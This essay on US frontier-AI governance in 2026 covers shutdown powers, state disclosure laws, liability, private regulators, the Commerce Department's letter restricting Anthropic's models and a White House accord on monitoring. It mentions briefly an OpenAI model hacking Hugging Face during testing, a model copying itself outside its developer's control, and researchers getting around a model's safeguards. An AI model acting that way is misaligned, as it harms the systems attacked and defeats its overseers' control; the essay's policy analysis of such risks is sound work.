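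The bill also defines the grounds for an order loosely. One of them is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Chatbots behave oddly every day, so an official who disliked a company could probably find an example. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who should be able to shut a system down, what they could shut off and when.

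Even a short-lived order can do a lot of damage. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it had to cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). The department had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around one model's safeguards. That may have been a good reason, but no court examined it before the controls ended.

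The law on what counts as urgent is unsettled. When the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation in April, it said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including which national-security interests are urgent enough to justify shortened procedures (quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Congress could answer that question for AI by listing the emergencies that qualify, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control.

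A workable compromise would let the government act first and make it justify its action soon afterwards. One precedent is the temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can grant without hearing the other side but which normally lasts no more than fourteen days. An official could keep an AI model off the market for the same period. To extend the ban, the government would have to prove its case to a judge. The model would stay off the market while the judge decided, because losing money to a mistaken shutdown is less serious than a mistaken release that might be impossible to reverse.

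The FRONTIER Act is more cautious than Lieu's bill about how long an order lasts, but an order's first 45 days would escape most court review. Shortening that period to 14 days would make it less useful to an official who wanted to help a competitor, while still leaving enough time to contain most accidents. The developer would need to be present when a judge decided on any longer order. The court that approves American surveillance of foreign agents usually hears only from the government, and it has rejected very few requests.

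## What happens if frontier AI is not licensed?

Having no licences is the simplest way to keep them from becoming privileges, and opponents of licensing would rather rely on disclosure, lawsuits or private inspectors. Yet the absence of a licensing law does not necessarily leave release decisions to the companies. The United States has no such law for frontier AI, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, even though no statute required developers to get approval before a release.

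### State transparency laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

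Neither law lets an official stop a release. A company could publish a report that its model had done badly on a biological weapons safety test and start selling the model the same day. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have forbidden the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that clause removed in negotiations. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its August revenue pace.

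Disclosure can still prevent some harm, because California protects employees who report dangers, and courts and journalists can hold a company to its published plan. However, the usefulness of a reporting requirement depends on how the law defines an incident. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) points out that the state laws do not cover an OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face in July. California defines reportable incidents mostly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count.

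These laws pose little threat to start-ups or to the leading companies. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt as the national standard. A national standard would spare small developers from having to follow different rules in every state, and it would also write into federal law a standard that OpenAI had campaigned for.

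### Liability and the size of the defendant

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful before it releases a model, but only if the company has enough to lose. Suppose that a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of a disaster by Δp, and that the disaster would do harm worth H. The public gains from the precaution if

Δp × H > c.

A company cannot lose more than its assets, A. Even if the courts always made it pay, it would have a financial reason to take the precaution only if

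Δp × min(H, A) > c.

If a $30 million test would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $100 million to the public. It is worth just as much to a company with $500 billion in assets, which could be made to pay for the whole disaster. A start-up with $2 billion could lose only that amount, so the test is worth just $2 million to it and it would do better to skip the test. Rogers's research on medical devices fits this pattern, since the safety gains from lawsuits came mainly from larger firms.

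Liability therefore puts little pressure on small companies, whether or not their models are safe. Congress could correct this by requiring developers to carry insurance. But then a start-up that no insurer would cover could not sell its model, so compulsory insurance amounts to a licence issued by insurance companies. Insurers would at least earn money by covering developers, and a start-up that one insurer refused could try another.

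### Regulating companies, or letting them choose a regulator

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying safety rules to companies instead of models. The rules would cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. The paper estimates that five to ten American firms are building frontier models.

Their main argument is that training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models of this type also improve when they get more time to work on a question, which a limit on training compute does not account for. It is also unclear how to count a failed training run that the company restarts halfway, or the computing used to generate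 training data. Rules for companies could also cover problems that testing a finished model would not reveal, such as an employee sabotaging the safety systems.

Under the proposal, a small developer would have no duties until its spending matched a large developer's, which is an advantage over a fixed compute threshold. But a company can imitate a leading model for much less than the original cost, so the rules would miss some capable models. The proposal also leaves open what the rules should require. Lawmakers could require anything from a yearly report to a full licence, and only the licence would stop a release by default.

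Dean Ball, one of the two authors, made a different proposal the same year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing its models. Developers could choose which body regulated them, and the government could withdraw authorisation from any body that was too lax.

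Competition between regulators should keep down costs and delays, and a start-up that one body treated badly could go to another. But a developer might choose the body with the easiest standard. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those agencies gave many bad securities their top rating. The government's power to withdraw authorisation is the right remedy in principle, though officials might notice a lax regulator only after a disaster. A developer could also give up its certificate and release a model anyway, if it was willing to risk the lawsuits.

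### Narayanan, Kapoor and Brookings on licensing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2023 essay that licensing AI was neither feasible nor effective. The cost of training a given model keeps falling, so a government would have to watch more and more developers, at home and abroad, to keep a capability out of the wrong hands. They also expected licensing to concentrate the market. If most of the economy ran on two or three models, a flaw in one would affect every organisation that relied on it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences against attackers, whichever model they use. For example, banks and hospitals would fix their software faster, and companies that make DNA would screen their orders.

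Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued in a 2023 piece for the Brookings Institution that a federal licence would strengthen the leading companies' position. He preferred a specialist agency that would impose a duty of care on all of them and enforce standards as the technology changed.

Falling costs are a strong argument that a licence could not keep a capability scarce for ever, but a weaker argument against using one to delay its spread. The first model with a new capability still needs large data centres that a government can find, and imitators have lately taken about six months to catch up. Hospitals could use those months to repair their software, so delay can complement resilience. Falling costs are also irrelevant when the danger comes from the developer's own model during testing, as it did at Hugging Face. Wheeler's agency would also have to get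 its expertise from somewhere, so incumbents could influence it much as they might influence a licensing body.

| Approach | Can it stop a release? | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | No; a company must publish its findings, not act on them | Light; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue |
| Liability | Only through fear of damages | Light, and too weak when the company could not pay |
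| Rules for large companies | Depends on the duties lawmakers attach | None until spending passes the threshold |
| Competing private regulators | A certifier can refuse, but the developer can leave | Voluntary, though customers may insist on a certificate |
| Resilience | No; it limits the damage afterwards | No burden as developers |

If the worst outcome is a damaging but recoverable accident, some mixture of these measures would probably be enough, and would threaten competition much less than a licence. None of them would reliably keep a model off the market once its developer had decided to sell it, though the American government found other ways to do that in 2026.

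### The order that disclaimed licensing

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Under the same section, officials must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may volunteer such a model for up to 30 days of government access before wider release, and then works with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The director could therefore decide whether a model is covered using a standard that its developer is not allowed to see.

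An earlier draft of the executive order had allowed 90 days for review. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in May, then called it off after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Officials had also discussed making companies wait for a government "green light". OpenAI reportedly favoured that idea, while Musk and Zuckerberg had reservations, according to the Miami Herald's *Donald Trump's AI Executive Order*. Incumbents therefore lobbied on both sides, and those who wanted less review got much of what they wanted. Musk and Zuckerberg may have believed, as they said, that review would harm the economy, but both also run companies that were trying to catch up with OpenAI.

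The promise not to license applied only to one section of the order, and another clause preserved every power that federal agencies already had by law. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A person close to the company, quoted in Freifeld's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said Anthropic had tested the model with the government beforehand and received approval to release it. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Amodei that no foreign national anywhere could use Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, without a licence from the department. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic shut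 off both models for everyone.

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without consulting the public. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but using one to restrict access to an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had concluded in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it had none. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

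Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but did not describe the evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the incompatible accounts that the two sides then gave. Sacks said the flaw Amazon had found in Fable's safeguards could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had turned up a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

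Some evidence suggests that officials singled Anthropic out. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, whose department had already blacklisted Anthropic, publicly celebrated the letter. But Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to harm it, and within two weeks the government was restraining OpenAI as well. The officials may have been retaliating against Anthropic or frightened by a new kind of model. A published standard would have made it much easier to tell which, because anyone could have checked whether Fable failed it and GPT-5.5 passed.

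On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, while Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. The dispute left Anthropic with continuing duties that no legislature had written and that none of its competitors is known to share.

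### Partners, requests and an unpublished rulebook

The government then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before the company had released it to anyone. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the 20 or so companies first given access, whereas OpenAI wrote only that their participation had been "shared with the government". When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had approval for the public launch, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release.

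Both descriptions can be true. OpenAI broke no law by releasing a model, and it had just watched Anthropic lose two.

The unpublished August framework was the one the June order had called for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went through the final version at the White House with a small group of companies, which could not copy or photograph it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that threaten national security, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

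Leaving out open-weight models could help small developers by sparing them review, but some fear that customers will prefer a closed model the government has examined. Companies left out of the discussions also have trouble volunteering for a process they cannot read about. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports this worry within the industry. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce the key documents.

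No one has shown that a small company has lost a sale because of the framework, but the large companies have a clear advantage. They know roughly what the reviewers want and can prepare for it, much as experienced drug companies do with the FDA, although the FDA publishes its guidance for everyone.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should then assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors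 should oversee the whole process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment but no fine. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

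The accord requires nothing of smaller developers, which is its main attraction for anyone worried about monopoly. But the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. In an American negligence case, a court may treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what a careful company would do, so a start-up sued over an accident could be judged against standards that its largest competitors wrote.

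### Is informal permission closer to a crown grant?

The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who opposes most AI regulation, also calls it "de facto licensing". If they are right, the four questions about crown grants should also apply to this system.

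The government has not limited the number of developers, and nobody has received the sole right to sell a chatbot. There is also no evidence that officials took money for a decision. In these respects the events of 2026 were much milder than the grants to Darcy or Mompesson. The closest thing to a monopoly was early access for trusted partners. A security firm among the 20 companies with early access to GPT-5.6 had a head start of almost two weeks over a rival without it, and outsiders could not find out how to qualify.

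Competitors stood to gain from the refusals. Fable's users had to go elsewhere for the 18 days it was switched off. In February, OpenAI had signed a contract for the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. OpenAI could have benefited from either measure without having sought it.

The department's decisions were hard to challenge. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June letter, which had no end date, but export-control law exempts such decisions from most of the usual procedures for court review. Lutnick's right to reimpose the licence resembles the clause in Jacobean patents that let the crown cancel a grant it found inconvenient. Like the patent holders, Anthropic therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

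*The Captured Exception*, an essay on the letter, finds a closer parallel in the 1680s, when the crown challenged the City of London's charter by demanding to know what authority the City had for its powers. The comparison is apt because both governments acted against one named body instead of changing a general law. But Charles II at least had to get a judgment from a court. The Tudor and Stuart monarchs also granted monopolies openly, so traders could find out what they were forbidden to sell.

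A statutory licence with a published standard and a right of appeal would be further from the crown's practice than this, though a badly drafted one might not be. If a statute let officials refuse any model they considered an unacceptable risk, and keep their evidence secret, it would do little more than give the June letter a firmer legal basis.

### Are voluntary arrangements easier to leave?

Defenders of the informal system can reply that it is at least temporary. A new president could withdraw the June order with a signature, and the companies can leave the accord at any time. The Anthropic controls ended in under three weeks, and a new statute would probably have taken longer than that to reach a committee. Licensing statutes rarely disappear, as Carollo and colleagues found for occupations. If AI turns out to be less dangerous than people feared in 2026, the country won't be left with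 a permanent agency it doesn't need.

This is a good argument about the country's freedom to change course, but a poor one about the companies' freedom to refuse. Suppose that complying with a request costs a developer d, and that refusing brings a chance q of a punishment costing L. The developer will comply whenever

d < q × L.

If a two-week delay costs a developer $100 million, and refusing to wait carries a one-in-ten chance of a shutdown that would cost $3 billion, the expected cost of refusing is $300 million. The developer will therefore agree to wait even if it thinks the request is foolish. These figures are invented. Before 12 June a company might have put the chance of a shutdown near zero, but afterwards it could not. Requests are also easier for officials, because they need no hearing and leave no order for a judge to examine.

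Some of the strongest opponents of an AI licence have concluded that Congress should act. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* warns that Anthropic may use the episode to promote the approval system it already wanted, but still calls for a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures. The Cato Institute also thinks the episode strengthens the case for a law.

That law need not require a licence, and a licensing requirement alone would not have prevented the June letter. Export controls would still exist after Congress created an AI agency, and an official who disliked the agency's decision could still write to the company directly. To prevent this, a statute would have to make its own procedure the only way to hold back a model for safety reasons. The FRONTIER Act would do so only for imminent catastrophic risks. Congress could extend that rule to national-security grounds such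 as the one Lutnick cited, whether or not it licensed developers.
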